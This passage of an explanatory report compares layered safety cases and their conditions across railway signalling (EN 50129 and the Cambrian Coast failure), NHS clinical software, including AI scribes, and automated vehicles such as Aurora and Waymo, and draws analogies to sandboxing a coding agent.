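| Generic application | An interlocking for a class of similar stations | The combined products, and the process for configuring them, are safe for that kind of station | The layout, data and installation at each station |
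| Specific application | The interlocking at one named station | This system is adequately safe here, as designed and as built | What operators and maintainers must keep doing |

The specific case has two parts. The first covers the design for the site, including whether engineers entered the right track data. The second covers the physical installation, with evidence that includes tests on site and a comparison of the finished system with its design.

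The generic levels save work because one authority can accept a product based on an assessment made for another authority. The standard does not allow this for specific applications. Hospital software in England has only two levels, with one safety case from the maker and one from the hospital.

In Ireland, only the specific case can support authorisation to put a system into service, according to O'Sullivan's *Checklist for evaluation of a Project Safety Case*, which the national regulator uses to evaluate applications. This is probably because the applicant must also identify the exact equipment, its position on the network, its interfaces with the rest of the railway and the environmental conditions. A generic case cannot include these details because it is written before a site is chosen. The specific case's conclusion still depends on people fulfilling the remaining application conditions,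 but by then the regulator can see who those people are.

The Commission for Railway Regulation (CRR) still sees value in the generic levels. In its guidance on safety plans, it asks applicants to consider whether they might reuse a product, since standard "building blocks" reduce the assessment each new project needs.

The same division would suit a coding agent. The agent's maker could write the product case, and a company's security team could write a generic application case for the agent in the company's standard virtual machine. The people who run a particular group of machines could write the specific case, since only they can check what is actually on those machines.

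### How an assumption becomes a condition

Suppose a maker has tested its signal controller with cables of up to 500 metres, and that a longer cable could distort the controller's commands. In the product case, the maker assumes that no cable will be longer than this. Abbott Risk Consulting's *international Engineering Safety Management Good Practice Handbook* (2022), a guide for the rail industry, advises engineers to consider whether they can confirm an assumption as fact before making it. The maker can't confirm this one because it doesn't know where its customers will put their signals. It therefore turns the assumption into an instruction: "Do not connect a signal through more than 500 metres of cable."

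EN 50129 requires such a condition whenever the maker cannot fully meet a safety requirement within the product. More generic products usually need more conditions, because their makers know less about how customers will use them.

Each condition must relate to at least one hazard. If the maker can't name one, either the condition has nothing to do with safety or the hazard analysis is incomplete. The condition also needs a unique identifier and a named type of recipient, such as an installer or a maintainer. Recipients must be able to understand it without other documents, and any translations must agree. The standard's template adds a short title, the condition's origin and examples of how a recipient could show compliance.

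The installer can then close each condition with evidence, such as a record of the measured cable lengths, or pass all or part of it on. If the maker also requires a yearly inspection, the installer passes that condition to the maintenance company, because inspections must continue after the line opens. Any condition that matters for continued safe operation must eventually reach the operator or maintainer.

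Abbott Risk Consulting's handbook adds that a condition remains open until the recipient confirms that it understands the condition and accepts responsibility for it. Without this rule, an installer could put the inspection on page 200 of a manual and consider the condition closed.

### The missing speed limits on the Cambrian Coast line

On the morning of 20 October 2017, the signalling system on the Cambrian Coast line in Wales failed to send temporary speed limits to four trains. One train approached a level crossing at 80 km/h, where the limit was 30 km/h to give people enough warning to cross. No accident resulted, according to *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a summary from Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB).

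RAIB's full report, *Cambrian Coast line* (2019), traces the failure to an assumption that nobody had written down as a requirement. On this line, a computer called the radio block centre sends trains their permission to move and their speed limits. Each restart erased the temporary limits from its memory, and it restarted itself 10 to 12 times a year. A separate system called GEST was supposed to send the temporary limits again after each restart.

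The railway needed speed limits to meet safety integrity level 4, the highest of four levels, but the supplier, Ansaldo STS, had designed GEST to level 2. Its designers made up the difference by requiring a signaller to compare the limits on GEST's screen with a printed list before trains could run again.

The check could work only if the screen's information was independent of the upload, but a single part of GEST's software both uploaded the limits and updated the screen. When that part failed, probably because of a corrupted database, the radio block centre received no limits and the screen kept showing the old ones as active.

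The importance of independence is easiest to see in a formula:

P(unnoticed loss) = P(upload fails) × P(screen looks right, given that the upload failed).

As an invented example, suppose the upload fails after one restart in 1,000, an independent screen wrongly looks right in one in 1,000 of those failures, and signallers never misread the screen. An unnoticed loss would then happen once in a million restarts, or about once in 90,000 years at 11 restarts a year. If the same fault always disables both the upload and the screen, the screen would wrongly look right after every failed upload, and an unnoticed loss would happen about once in 90 years.

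Neither the system nor the software requirements explicitly called for separate paths. RAIB thought the team in Spain that developed the software probably did not know these were needed. The hazard log required the screen to agree with the data from the radio block centre, but the test that supposedly verified this did not cover a software failure of this kind.

GEST also had no generic product safety case. Ansaldo had adapted it for a French high-speed line as well, and the French client, SNCF, had not asked for one. The Welsh project relied on the French documents and an analysis of the differences. Before the French line entered service, its design changed so that the radio block centre kept temporary speed limits through a restart and French staff did not have to verify them. Ansaldo considered the same change unnecessary in Wales because it trusted the signallers' check.

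The table reconstructs how one condition could have passed through all three levels: "After a restart, and before trains run, confirm that the radio block centre holds the right speed limits, using information that does not depend on GEST's upload."

| Level | What the safety case could have done | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Generic product (GEST) | State that GEST restores limits only to level 2, and pass the condition to any system that needs level 4 | Nobody wrote a product case |
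| Generic application (the control system that includes GEST) | Remove the need for the condition by using permanent memory, or adopt the signallers' check and show that the screen is independent | The designers adopted the check, but nobody showed that the screen was independent |
| Specific application (the Cambrian lines) | Test the check with GEST deliberately disabled, then pass the procedure to the signallers | The signallers received a procedure that relied on GEST's screen |

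If the designers had chosen the signallers' check, they would have had to ask GEST's developers for an independent screen. Following a condition through the levels can therefore lead to a change in the product.

The control centre's later procedure does meet the condition. After a restart, staff restart the system again and use a separate data logger to confirm the upload. Maintenance staff also check daily that trains are receiving the limits.

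RAIB concluded that a rigorously prepared product safety case would probably have exposed the flaw. That is plausible, since whoever wrote it would have had to state what GEST could guarantee by itself, but it isn't certain, because Ansaldo had already considered an incorrect display in its hazard analysis without discovering the shared software. Hitachi STS, Ansaldo's successor, told RAIB that a product case would have been impossible because GEST ran on commercial hardware and software. The 2018 edition of the standard, which came after GEST's design, weakens this objection. It lets engineers treat bought-in equipment as a black box if they identify its dangerous failures and show that these cannot credibly happen, prove the equipment safe to the required level, or add something outside it that forces a safe state in time.

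### When one safety case depends on another

Under EN 50129, a safety case must list every other safety case it depends on. It must show that each condition in those cases has been met or carried forward, and record the versions of any generic products or applications. An assessor can then rely on the earlier independent assessment without repeating it.

The version matters because an assessment of one design may not apply to the next. In Wales, the independent assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, noticed that it had not seen a full assessment of the right French version of GEST and raised this as a comment in its most serious category. It closed the comment after receiving SNCF's review of the French system, but that review predated the change to the memory. RAIB thought the assessor or Network Rail, which owns the line, might have reviewed later changes if the documents had described the French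 design as unfinished.

The 2018 edition also requires evidence that faults in a part with a lower integrity level cannot reduce the safety of the whole system. GEST was such a part. In an agent product, the corresponding part might be a tool server that runs outside the sandbox.

### When the product or its use changes

An operator must assess every proposed change for its effect on safety, even if the change is made for unrelated reasons. If the change could affect the system, connected systems or their environment, engineers repeat the relevant part of the safety work and update the safety case. The reissued case refers to a release note that gives the complete configuration, with the current and previous versions of everything that changed.

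Ariane 5 showed that a change of use can matter even when the product stays the same. Under NEN's text, a safety case covers only the range of outside influences in the system's specification, including climate, vibration, altitude and electrical conditions. Beyond that range, safety is not assured without special measures. An agent's maker could define a similar range by operating system, sandbox type, network access and connected tools.

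For bought-in equipment, the standard requires a strategy for handling the supplier's changes, such as disabling automatic software updates. This would keep an agent's safety case matched to the version the company tested, but it would also delay fixes for security flaws. The standard notes that the need for fast security updates conflicts with the need to thoroughly test and approve safety-related software before any update. A company could reduce the delay by automating its sandbox tests and running them on each new version before releasing it to staff.

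### The 2026 edition

No changes to the three levels or to application conditions have been announced for the new edition. BSI's *BS EN 50129:2026* (2026), the British version, lists the significant technical changes, which concern tests in service before final approval, software tools, cybersecurity, electrical insulation and functions with the lowest safety demands. Much of the material on technical safety reports has moved into a table. The sections on generic and specific cases and on dependencies between cases remain, followed by a new one on reports for the least demanding functions. The contents of the 2024 draft, listed in CENELEC's *EN 50129:2026* (2026), also include the section on managing application conditions. The wording of individual rules may still have changed.

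An addition to the standard's scope is relevant to systems that engineers update piece by piece. After a partial modification, the changed part may comply with the new edition and the rest with the old one, so the whole system may no longer comply with any single edition. Its safety case needs to record which edition applies to each part. Countries have until 31 May 2029 to withdraw conflicting national standards.

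### Where application conditions fail

Each condition creates a dependency between two organisations, so a long list makes a product expensive to install. *Safety-related Application Conditions* (Bitsch and Gough, 2012) describes how signalling companies increasingly build systems from different suppliers' modules, which makes clear boundaries between modules more important. Too many conditions, or overly strict ones, can also discourage customers from using a product.

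The standard lists several bad practices. Manufacturers sometimes present ordinary product information as a condition, or pass on a problem they could have solved in the design. Other conditions are ambiguous, lack necessary information, or are impossible or unreasonable to apply. The most dangerous are conditions that people wrongly believe they have implemented, because the paperwork then looks complete.

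The simplest remedy is fewer conditions. The standard recommends listing only the necessary ones, without duplicates, in one separate document. Abbott Risk Consulting advises makers to consider removing a condition by changing the design before they pass it on, while weighing the effort and any new risks. The French line did this when it moved temporary limits to permanent memory, so staff no longer had to do a check after a restart.

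Conditions are harder to handle when the recipient cannot meet them. The rule "meet it or pass it on" does not by itself prevent an installer from passing an impossible condition to an operator, but the handbook requires the recipient to accept responsibility, which gives the operator a chance to refuse. A recipient that cannot meet a condition should assess how this affects the risk and reduce the risk if it is unacceptable. If the maker cannot reach the right recipient, it should transfer the condition to someone who can assign it, so that responsibility is never lost.

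Acceptance helps only if the recipient understands the conditions it is accepting. Network Rail reviewed GEST's safety documents but did not notice that they lacked a requirement for separate paths. RAIB thought Network Rail probably lacked the experience to examine the documents rigorously enough, and recommended a mandatory safety assurance procedure for its work as a client on projects of this kind. The rail regulator closed that recommendation in March 2023, as Stewart (2023) reported in *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line*.

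None of these remedies helps with an assumption that nobody has noticed. The handbook therefore advises engineers to look for assumptions that others have made about their product, with help from people who know the wider system. It then advises them to make each assumption true or warn those who rely on it. GEST's developers might have discovered the signallers' check this way.

### Three conditions for an agent without network access

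Suppose the safety case for a coding agent claims that code the agent runs cannot send data to other systems. The program that contacts the language model runs outside the sandbox, so the code inside needs no network connection. The maker cannot configure each customer's machines, so it might issue conditions like these, which are invented but follow the standard's template.

| Field | AC-1 | AC-2 | AC-3 |
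|---|---|---|---|
| Title | No network for the agent's code | No unapproved tools | New test after every change |
| Origin | Hazard analysis, item 4 | Hazard analysis, item 7 | Hazard analysis, item 9 |
| Hazard | The agent's code sends private files to another system | A tool outside the sandbox sends the files instead | An update reopens the network and nobody notices |
| Receiver | Administrator who sets up the sandbox | Administrator who approves tools | Team that maintains the machines |
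| Text | Block every network connection from the sandbox, including connections to the company's own servers. | Connect the agent only to tools on the supplied list, all of which work without a network. | After any change to the operating system, sandbox or network policy, keep the agent switched off until the AC-1 test passes. |
| Verification | Run the supplied connection test inside the sandbox, where every attempt must fail, and outside it, where the same test must succeed. | Compare the connected tools on each machine with the list. | Compare the dates of the test results with the machine's record of changes. |

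AC-1 includes a test outside the sandbox to guard against a mistake like the one in Wales. A broken connection test would report no connections from anywhere, which would look the same as perfect isolation.

The maker should build the product so that the agent stops if the sandbox cannot start, rather than adding this as a fourth condition for customers to meet. Every customer who needs the sandbox needs the same setting, and some would forget it.

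A company could probably meet all three conditions on servers it manages centrally. On laptops where developers install their own tools, the administrator cannot meet AC-2. Passing this condition on to the developers would work only if they agreed to use nothing outside the list and the company could check that they complied. Otherwise the company should restrict what they can install or leave the laptops out of the claim.

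## Hospital software in England: one safety case from the maker, one from the hospital

A hospital in England that installs software for patient care should have two safety cases for it. The maker writes one about the product, under the standard DCB0129. The hospital writes the other about its own use of the product, under DCB0160. The maker's case can serve every customer, but each hospital has to write its own. There is no middle level like the railways' generic application. Usually nobody outside the hospital checks either document.

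### The two standards and their legal force

The standards first appeared in 2009, and the current versions date from 2018. NHS England, which oversees the National Health Service (NHS) in England, now maintains them. Both the maker and the hospital need a clinical safety officer, a clinician trained in digital safety. The hospital's officer describes the hazards, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and the hospital's executives then decide whether to use the product.

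NHS bodies have a legal duty to "have regard to" the standards, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. This is weaker than a duty to comply, though people often call the standards mandatory. The standard NHS contract also requires hospitals to follow them. Parliament has since created a stronger "must comply" duty, and a further change in February 2026 allowed it to cover IT suppliers as well. This duty is likely to apply to future versions of the standards, but it does not apply to the 2018 versions.

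The 2018 versions of the standards still apply. A public consultation on them ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, and NHS England plans to publish a response before it revises anything. It has a deadline because the notices behind current NHS information standards cease to be valid after July 2027, according to the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates risks to patients.

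### What a hazard log records

The main working document in both safety cases is the hazard log. For each hazard, it records the possible harm to patients, the controls that reduce the risk, and a final estimate of the risk.

Organisations fill in these logs differently. NHS England's template has columns for "initial clinical risk" and "existing controls", and *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6*, by the consultancy Safehand, describes widespread confusion about both. Safehand is asked about them on every course it runs. If "initial" means before any controls in one log and after the built-in controls in another, a hospital that receives a log cannot tell how much of a low rating depends on a control that it may not have.

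Makers rarely remove every hazard, so part of the risk passes to the hospital. The *Clinical Referral clinical safety case report*, which covers a standard for referral letters, identifies 34 potential hazards and has a section called "Hazards transferred to implementation". The Royal College of Physicians' *Record standards safety case* also passes remaining risks to implementers, with guidance, and stresses that they must treat this guidance as a requirement when they build their systems. Transferred hazards serve the same purpose as application conditions on the railways.

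### A wrong allergy in two hazard logs

An ambient scribe, an AI tool that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinician's note, might record the wrong allergy. In 2025 the NHS issued a national alert because staff had entered penicillin allergies in prescribing systems as allergies to penicillamine, a different drug. Some patients then received penicillin-based antibiotics, and at least one reportedly died. Alphabetical menus had made the two names easy to confuse. The names also sound alike, so a scribe could plausibly make the same mistake. The entries below are invented.

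| Field | Maker's log (DCB0129) | Hospital's log (DCB0160) |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The draft note names penicillamine when the patient said penicillin | The patient's approved record shows the wrong allergy |
| Causes | Similar names, background noise, unfamiliar accents | Clinicians approve notes in a hurry, and the record system copies the allergy automatically |
| Possible harm | A clinician prescribes penicillin and the patient has a severe reaction | The same |
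| Controls | The software highlights every allergy and saves nothing until a clinician approves it | The clinician reads the allergy back to the patient before approving the note |
| Evidence | Error rate on test recordings | Regular checks of approved notes in each clinic |
| Remaining risk | The software still makes some errors, so the hospital must ensure that clinicians check each draft | Some errors get past the clinician, and the executives decide whether the risk is acceptable |

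The maker may have rated the remaining risk as low because it assumed that a clinician would review every draft. If so, the hospital cannot count that review as an extra safeguard and needs to test the assumption instead.

Suppose the scribe makes this error in one of every 1,000 consultations in which a patient mentions a penicillin allergy, and a hospital has 10,000 such consultations a year. The hospital will get about ten wrong drafts a year. If its clinicians catch nine in ten of them, about one error a year will enter the records, but if they catch half, about five will. The maker can estimate how often the software makes the error, but only the hospital can find out how often its clinicians miss it.

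A clinician who checks the note while the patient is still in the room can ask about the allergy. One who approves the day's notes in the evening has to rely on memory, which using the scribe may have weakened. The University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients’ experiences* describes clinicians who did not recognise their own notes, or did not remember the patient at the next visit. These are individual reports and do not show how often this happens.

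NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* treats a connection to the electronic patient record as essential, partly because clinicians who copy and paste can introduce errors or paste a note into the wrong patient's record. But a connection can also pass the scribe's errors to other systems. If the scribe enters a penicillin allergy as penicillamine in the field that the prescribing system checks, the system will not warn about penicillin. The hospital could have staff fill in that field by hand, although the national alert arose from entries that staff had made themselves. Reading the allergy back to the patient guards against mistakes by both the scribe and staff.

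NHS England warns that scribes may perform worse with some accents and dialects, and with people who speak English as a second language. A maker's average error rate may therefore understate the rate at a particular clinic. NHS England also asks hospitals to train users, who may come to trust the drafts too much. A hospital that relies on temporary doctors will find it harder to show that everyone who approves notes has had this training.

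NHS England tells hospitals to collect and analyse their own monitoring data, independently of the maker's. For this hazard, a hospital could compare a sample of approved notes with the recordings, if it keeps the recordings long enough.

The two safety cases matter more because some scribes fall outside medical-device regulation. *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter from NHS England and the medicines regulator, confirms this for some products that only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. NHS England's own guidance still advises that AI summarising would probably make a scribe a medical device, which is hard to reconcile with the letter. A hospital therefore has to look closely at its particular product, and the guidance advises against relying on the supplier's declaration.

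HSSIB has begun investigating scribes in hospitals and expects to report in summer 2027. *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* explains that hospitals are adopting scribes faster, although nobody fully understands the safety implications.

### How many products have both safety cases

The NHS officially advises against adopting a product that does not meet the standards. In February and March 2025, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, tested how far organisations follow this advice. They sent freedom-of-information requests to 239 NHS organisations, mostly the trusts that run hospitals, and 204 (85%) replied. Of these, 178 reported how many products they used, for a total of 14,747 deployments. A product that ten hospitals use counts as ten deployments, because each hospital needs its own safety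 case.

| Safety cases the organisation reported | Share of deployments |
|---|---|
| Both | 17.3% |
| Maker's only | 8.7% |
| Hospital's only | 4.6% |
| Neither | 70.1% |

Not every organisation answered every question, so each share is based on a slightly different set of 8,500 to 9,300 deployments, and the shares add up to slightly more than 100%. Oskrochi and colleagues estimate that more than 10,000 deployments have neither safety case, assuming that deployments without compliance data resemble the rest.

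The true position could be better or worse. One organisation said it did not ask for the maker's safety case when buying software and did not record whether it had one. Some makers have therefore probably written safety cases that the hospital has no copy of, but a hospital cannot manage hazards described in a document it has never seen.

However, some organisations counted very few products. Hospital trusts' totals ranged from 3 to 1,115, and one respondent included only its "five core" record systems. Leaving out minor products probably makes compliance look better. On average, organisations had both safety cases for 34.7% of their products, twice the share across all deployments, so those with longer lists tended to report lower compliance.

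Oskrochi and colleagues also did not assess the quality of the safety cases. They know of some that were barely altered templates, and of others that hospitals had taken from elsewhere without adapting them to their own settings. An unadapted copy of a DCB0160 case is close to useless, because the case is meant to describe local use.

Some of the missing safety cases are for old software. A council of clinical safety officers has argued that systems which have run for many years without trouble probably carry less risk. Oskrochi and colleagues disagree, citing QRISK2, a calculator of heart-disease risk. In one supplier's version, a coding error lasted seven years and affected at least 260,000 people. As with the Therac-20, a clean record is evidence of safety only to the extent that people can notice and report failures.

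Thirteen organisations reported full compliance, with both safety cases for every product they used. The largest of these used 50 products, while the average hospital trust reported using 107.

### The makers' arguments

HSSIB's *Electronic prescribing and medicines administration*, a 2026 investigation of the software that hospitals use to prescribe drugs and record doses, describes how makers and hospitals view the arrangement. Several makers told HSSIB that they were responsible for safety only until a hospital configured the software. Hospitals can change workflows and alerts, sometimes without limit, and the makers argue that whoever makes a change should be responsible for the risk.

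There is good evidence that local configuration affects patient safety. An NHS testing programme called ePRaSE found that the same maker's prescribing system protected patients much better in some hospitals than in others. The results depended strongly on local configuration and maintenance, and less on the maker's design. HSSIB also describes the case of a four-year-old girl who received ten times the intended dose of a blood-thinning drug on five occasions. Her hospital had taken a system configured for adults and adapted it for children without clearly understanding the hazards this introduced. No maker's safety case could have covered that change unless the maker had known about it.

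The makers of hospital software designed it to be configurable, so they can foresee many of the changes hospitals will make. HSSIB contrasts them with aircraft makers, who must approve every change to safety-critical software, including its configuration. Approving every adjustment at every hospital would be slow and expensive. A maker could instead state which settings its safety case covers and require hospitals to consult the maker before going beyond them. An obvious limit to state would be on use for children.

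Makers also complained about how hospitals buy software. Some hospitals asked only a few broad questions about safety, and others worked through a checklist that could falsely reassure them. One maker had seen tenders that left out essential safety requirements that it knew the hospital would want.

### The hospitals' arguments

Hospitals reply that they cannot judge a product without information. According to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, any health organisation considering a product can request the maker's safety documents and should receive them. Yet staff told HSSIB that some makers withhold the documents until the hospital signs a contract, citing confidentiality or intellectual property. By then the hospital has lost most of its bargaining power. After an upgrade, some makers send only a note of the changes, without an updated safety case. This is a particular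 problem for AI scribes, because a new model may make different errors. NHS England's letter advises hospitals to secure contractual rights that cover model updates.

Many hospitals also lack the necessary skills. Oskrochi and colleagues report that clinical safety officers typically qualify after 9 to 12 hours of training, much of it online. The team that chooses a prescribing system usually disbands once the system is running, and few of its members will ever choose another. But some of the failings are the hospitals' own. One person told HSSIB that price was the only thing that mattered in the purchase.

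Other organisations mostly do not make up for this. Makers of prescribing software self-certify that they meet the requirements for the NHS's list of approved suppliers, and HSSIB found that people wrongly took being listed as a sign that a product was safe. NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* lists 30 makers of scribes but leaves all assurance to the local organisation. Some NHS England staff thought the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals, was responsible for monitoring the standards, but the commission told HSSIB that it does not enforce them. It might confirm that a hospital has a safety case but would be unlikely to assess it.

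Software for general practitioners is assessed differently. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires makers to submit their plan, safety case and hazard log for a full assessment, after which NHS England's safety group issues an authority to release the product. Doing the same for hospital software would be a sensible way to divide the work, because one expert team could judge each product once instead of hundreds of hospitals each attempting it with less information. HSSIB has recommended external assurance for prescribing software but left the details to the NHS and the government.

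Hospitals would still have to examine their own configuration, staff and workflow, and ePRaSE's results suggest that this should include testing the system as they have set it up. A company that buys a coding agent has to do the same for its own machines, and usually no outside body has already assessed the product.

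## Automated vehicles: claims that lapse when conditions change

Some claims in a driverless truck's safety case may lapse during a journey, because the truck can leave Dallas in clear weather and meet fog an hour later. The truck or its operator has to detect when this happens. A hospital's software, by contrast, usually stays in the setting its safety case describes until someone reconfigures it.

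### The operational design domain and UL 4600

An operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather, speeds and times of day, for which engineers designed an automated driving system. In a safety case, the domain serves as context, so the case's claims cover only those conditions.

Some limits, such as geographic ones, are easy to state. A document from CPUC, California's utilities regulator, shows the domain of the robotaxi company Waymo in northern California as a shaded area on a map, which the state enlarged in November 2025. Weather limits are harder to state because a computer can't apply a rule like "no heavy rain" until someone specifies how much rain is heavy and what will measure it.

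UL 4600 is an American standard for the safety cases of self-driving vehicles. According to its publisher, UL, the standard prescribes topics that a safety case must address but sets no pass mark for safety. It includes long lists of things to consider, and designers are expected to add whatever else their domain requires, according to the scope statement that ANSI reproduces. A company operating in Phoenix would presumably add dust storms, and one in Minneapolis would add snow that hides the lane markings. The safety case also has to cover what happens when a vehicle is outside its domain.

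The standard also requires operators to keep checking after launch whether the assumptions in the safety case are true and whether data from the road match its predictions. In a set of slides, Philip Koopman, an engineer who helped write UL 4600, asks who or what enforces the operational limits, and what happens if nobody can know the environment in full (Koopman, 2024).

### Aurora's driverless trucks

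Aurora, an American company, began hauling freight in driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston in April 2025 and has since widened the trucks' operating domain in steps.

| When | What Aurora added | What it offered in support |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Dallas to Houston, by day | Its own validation, since it had no driverless record yet |
| July and August 2025 | Driving at night | A separate validation of night driving |
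| October 2025 | Fort Worth to El Paso, about 600 miles | Validation of the new route, and over 100,000 driverless miles in total |
| Early 2026 | A network of ten routes, and driving in fog | A new software release, and 250,000 driverless miles without an incident |
| July 2026 | A new truck model with second-generation hardware | A separate safety case planned for the new trucks, and 440,000 miles by June |

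Aurora sought separate evidence for each step of its expansion. Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (2025) reported that the company was still validating the return trip from El Paso when it opened the route there. Separate validation makes sense because the two directions of a highway have different exits, signs and roadworks. Hawkins, in *Aurora driverless truck triple routes texas*, lists a software release for each main extension, so each version of the software has its own list of permitted conditions.

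The context also included the vehicle. Observers rode in the earlier trucks at the request of an Aurora partner. Aurora planned to run its new International trucks without observers, but only after completing a safety case for those trucks, according to a company announcement republished by Arizona Technology Council (2025). The launch was planned for the second quarter of 2026 but took place in July.

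Rallies' *Aurora Innovation Hits 250K Incident-Free Miles* reports the company's record from early 2026. With no incidents in 250,000 miles, the usual calculation for a failure-free record gives 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/250,000, or about one incident in 83,000 miles. That bound applies to the mix of conditions in which the trucks drove. If only 10,000 of those miles had been in fog (an invented figure), the bound for fog would be about one incident in 3,300 miles. The record provides no evidence about a condition that Aurora has just added, so the argument for each extension has to rest on tests that Aurora describes only in outline.

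California's rules require a company to complete a million test miles before it can deploy heavy driverless trucks there commercially. CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* explains that up to 400,000 of those miles may come from elsewhere, but only from a comparable operational design domain and with equivalent safety data. Aurora's miles in Texas may therefore count in California if the roads and weather are similar enough.

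*California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Aurora received one of the state's first permits to test autonomous trucks. Its commercial routes remain in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) reports that the freight carrier Hirschbach has agreed to buy 500 Aurora-powered vehicles. A fleet of that size would soon provide much better evidence about rare conditions, and would also encounter them more often.

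### Leaving the domain

A vehicle with nobody ready to take over has to respond by itself when it reaches the limits of its operating domain. It should reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, which usually means stopping out of traffic, perhaps with advice from remote staff. The right place to stop depends on why the vehicle is stopping, since it is dangerous to stop in a live freeway lane or on a road that is flooding.

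A dispatcher can enforce limits on routes and hours by refusing to send the vehicle, so the vehicle itself needs little intelligence to comply. But fog, floods and roadworks can appear after it has left. The vehicle then needs a measurable boundary, a sensor or data feed that detects the boundary in time, and a fallback that still works in the new conditions. In 2026, Waymo had trouble with both detection and fallback.

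On 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected that the water might be too deep, but responded wrongly by slowing down and driving on. Waymo filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles, with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

That same day, Waymo narrowed its "approved scope of operation" to exclude places and times with a high risk of flooding on faster roads, and enforced the change through its maps and weather-related controls. Narrowing the scope is a sensible emergency measure because it takes hours, while new driving software takes weeks or months. But safety then depends on forecasting where and when roads will flood, rather than on how the vehicle responds to a flooded road.

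In May, another empty car got stuck in floodwater in Atlanta. Claims Journal (2026) reported that Waymo monitors National Weather Service alerts, but that the car reached the water before the service issued one for flash flooding. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* adds that Waymo's other internal triggers had not taken effect either. An alert covers a region and takes time to issue, but the condition that mattered was the depth of water on one road.

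### Closed lanes that the cars did not recognise

Waymo's trouble with freeway construction lasted longer. In April, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says that the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

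Waymo stopped or restricted freeway driving after each group of incidents. It began installing new software on 16 June and returned to freeways on 25 June. But eight more incidents involving closed lanes occurred between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). None of these caused a collision or an injury.

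Starting 11 November, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reported that the state's order stands until Waymo shows it has taken effective corrective action. Waymo has also recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over closed lanes. At the end of November it was still developing a permanent remedy, so for now the recall keeps the cars off freeways.

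The claim "our cars do not drive in closed freeway lanes" thus failed in spring, seemed true again in summer and failed again in autumn. Excluding construction zones from the domain could not have prevented this, because a car that doesn't detect a construction zone can't detect that it has left its domain. Excluding all freeways does work, since a map shows where they are, but it also rules out a lot of driving that was probably safe.

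A second recall on the same day concerned police officers directing traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision in which a Waymo car had followed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Once the car could no longer see the officer, it apparently behaved as if the command had ended. A safety case should specify what the vehicle does when it can't tell whether a condition holds, and the cautious choice is to treat the condition as unmet.

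### Safety performance indicators

Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Even if that is right, a claim about closed lanes could still be false, because a fleet can have an excellent average while failing at one task. UL 4600 therefore calls for measurements tied to individual claims.

These are safety performance indicators. Each combines a metric with a threshold, and *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) requires the comparison between them to "condition a claim in a safety case". A measure of how smoothly a company's cars keep to their lanes is a safety performance indicator only if some claim depends on the result. When the metric crosses the threshold, the company knows which claim has lost its support. The table pairs metrics from Koopman (2021) with claims they could test.

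| Claim | Metric |
|---|---|
| The vehicle leaves pedestrians enough room | How often it enters the buffer zone around a pedestrian |
| The sensors detect obstacles reliably | The share of obstacles they miss |
| One kind of sensor still works when another fails | How often several sensors fail together |
| Technicians keep the vehicle in its approved condition | Defects in maintenance and inspection |

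The third row tests the assumption that sensors fail independently. If they often fail together, the safety case's risk estimate may be far too low for years before a crash reveals the error.

Choosing the threshold takes some arithmetic. Suppose a safety case claims that a fleet enters closed lanes once a month on average at most, a figure invented for this example. If the true average is exactly one and incidents occur independently, the chance of k or more in a month is

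P(N ≥ k) = 1 − e^(−1) × (1/0! + 1/1! + … + 1/(k−1)!).

The chance of two or more incidents is about 26%, so a company that withdrew the claim after two would often withdraw a true claim. The chance of four or more is about 2%, which makes four a reasonable threshold if the incidents are minor. If the claim were true, Waymo's eight incidents in 37 days would happen in only about one of every 22,000 37-day periods, so the claim would have been plainly false well before the three cars entered closed lanes on 9 November.

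An operator should not wait for a fourth incident if the first could kill a road worker. Claims about such incidents need leading indicators, which change before people get hurt. One might be the share of road closures that appear on the cars' maps before the first car arrives. Another might be the distance at which a car recognises the cones.

Developers also have to keep tracking indicators after a repair, because only later measurements can show that the claim is true again. NHTSA is investigating whether a software update failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Claims Journal reported that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

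### Conditional safety certificates

Indicators work over weeks and across a fleet, which is too slow for a truck entering fog. Schneider and Trapp proposed conditional safety certificates for decisions that a system has to make while it runs. These certificates list several guarantees, each with its own conditions, in a form that a computer can evaluate, whereas a conventional certificate gives one guarantee for one described setting.

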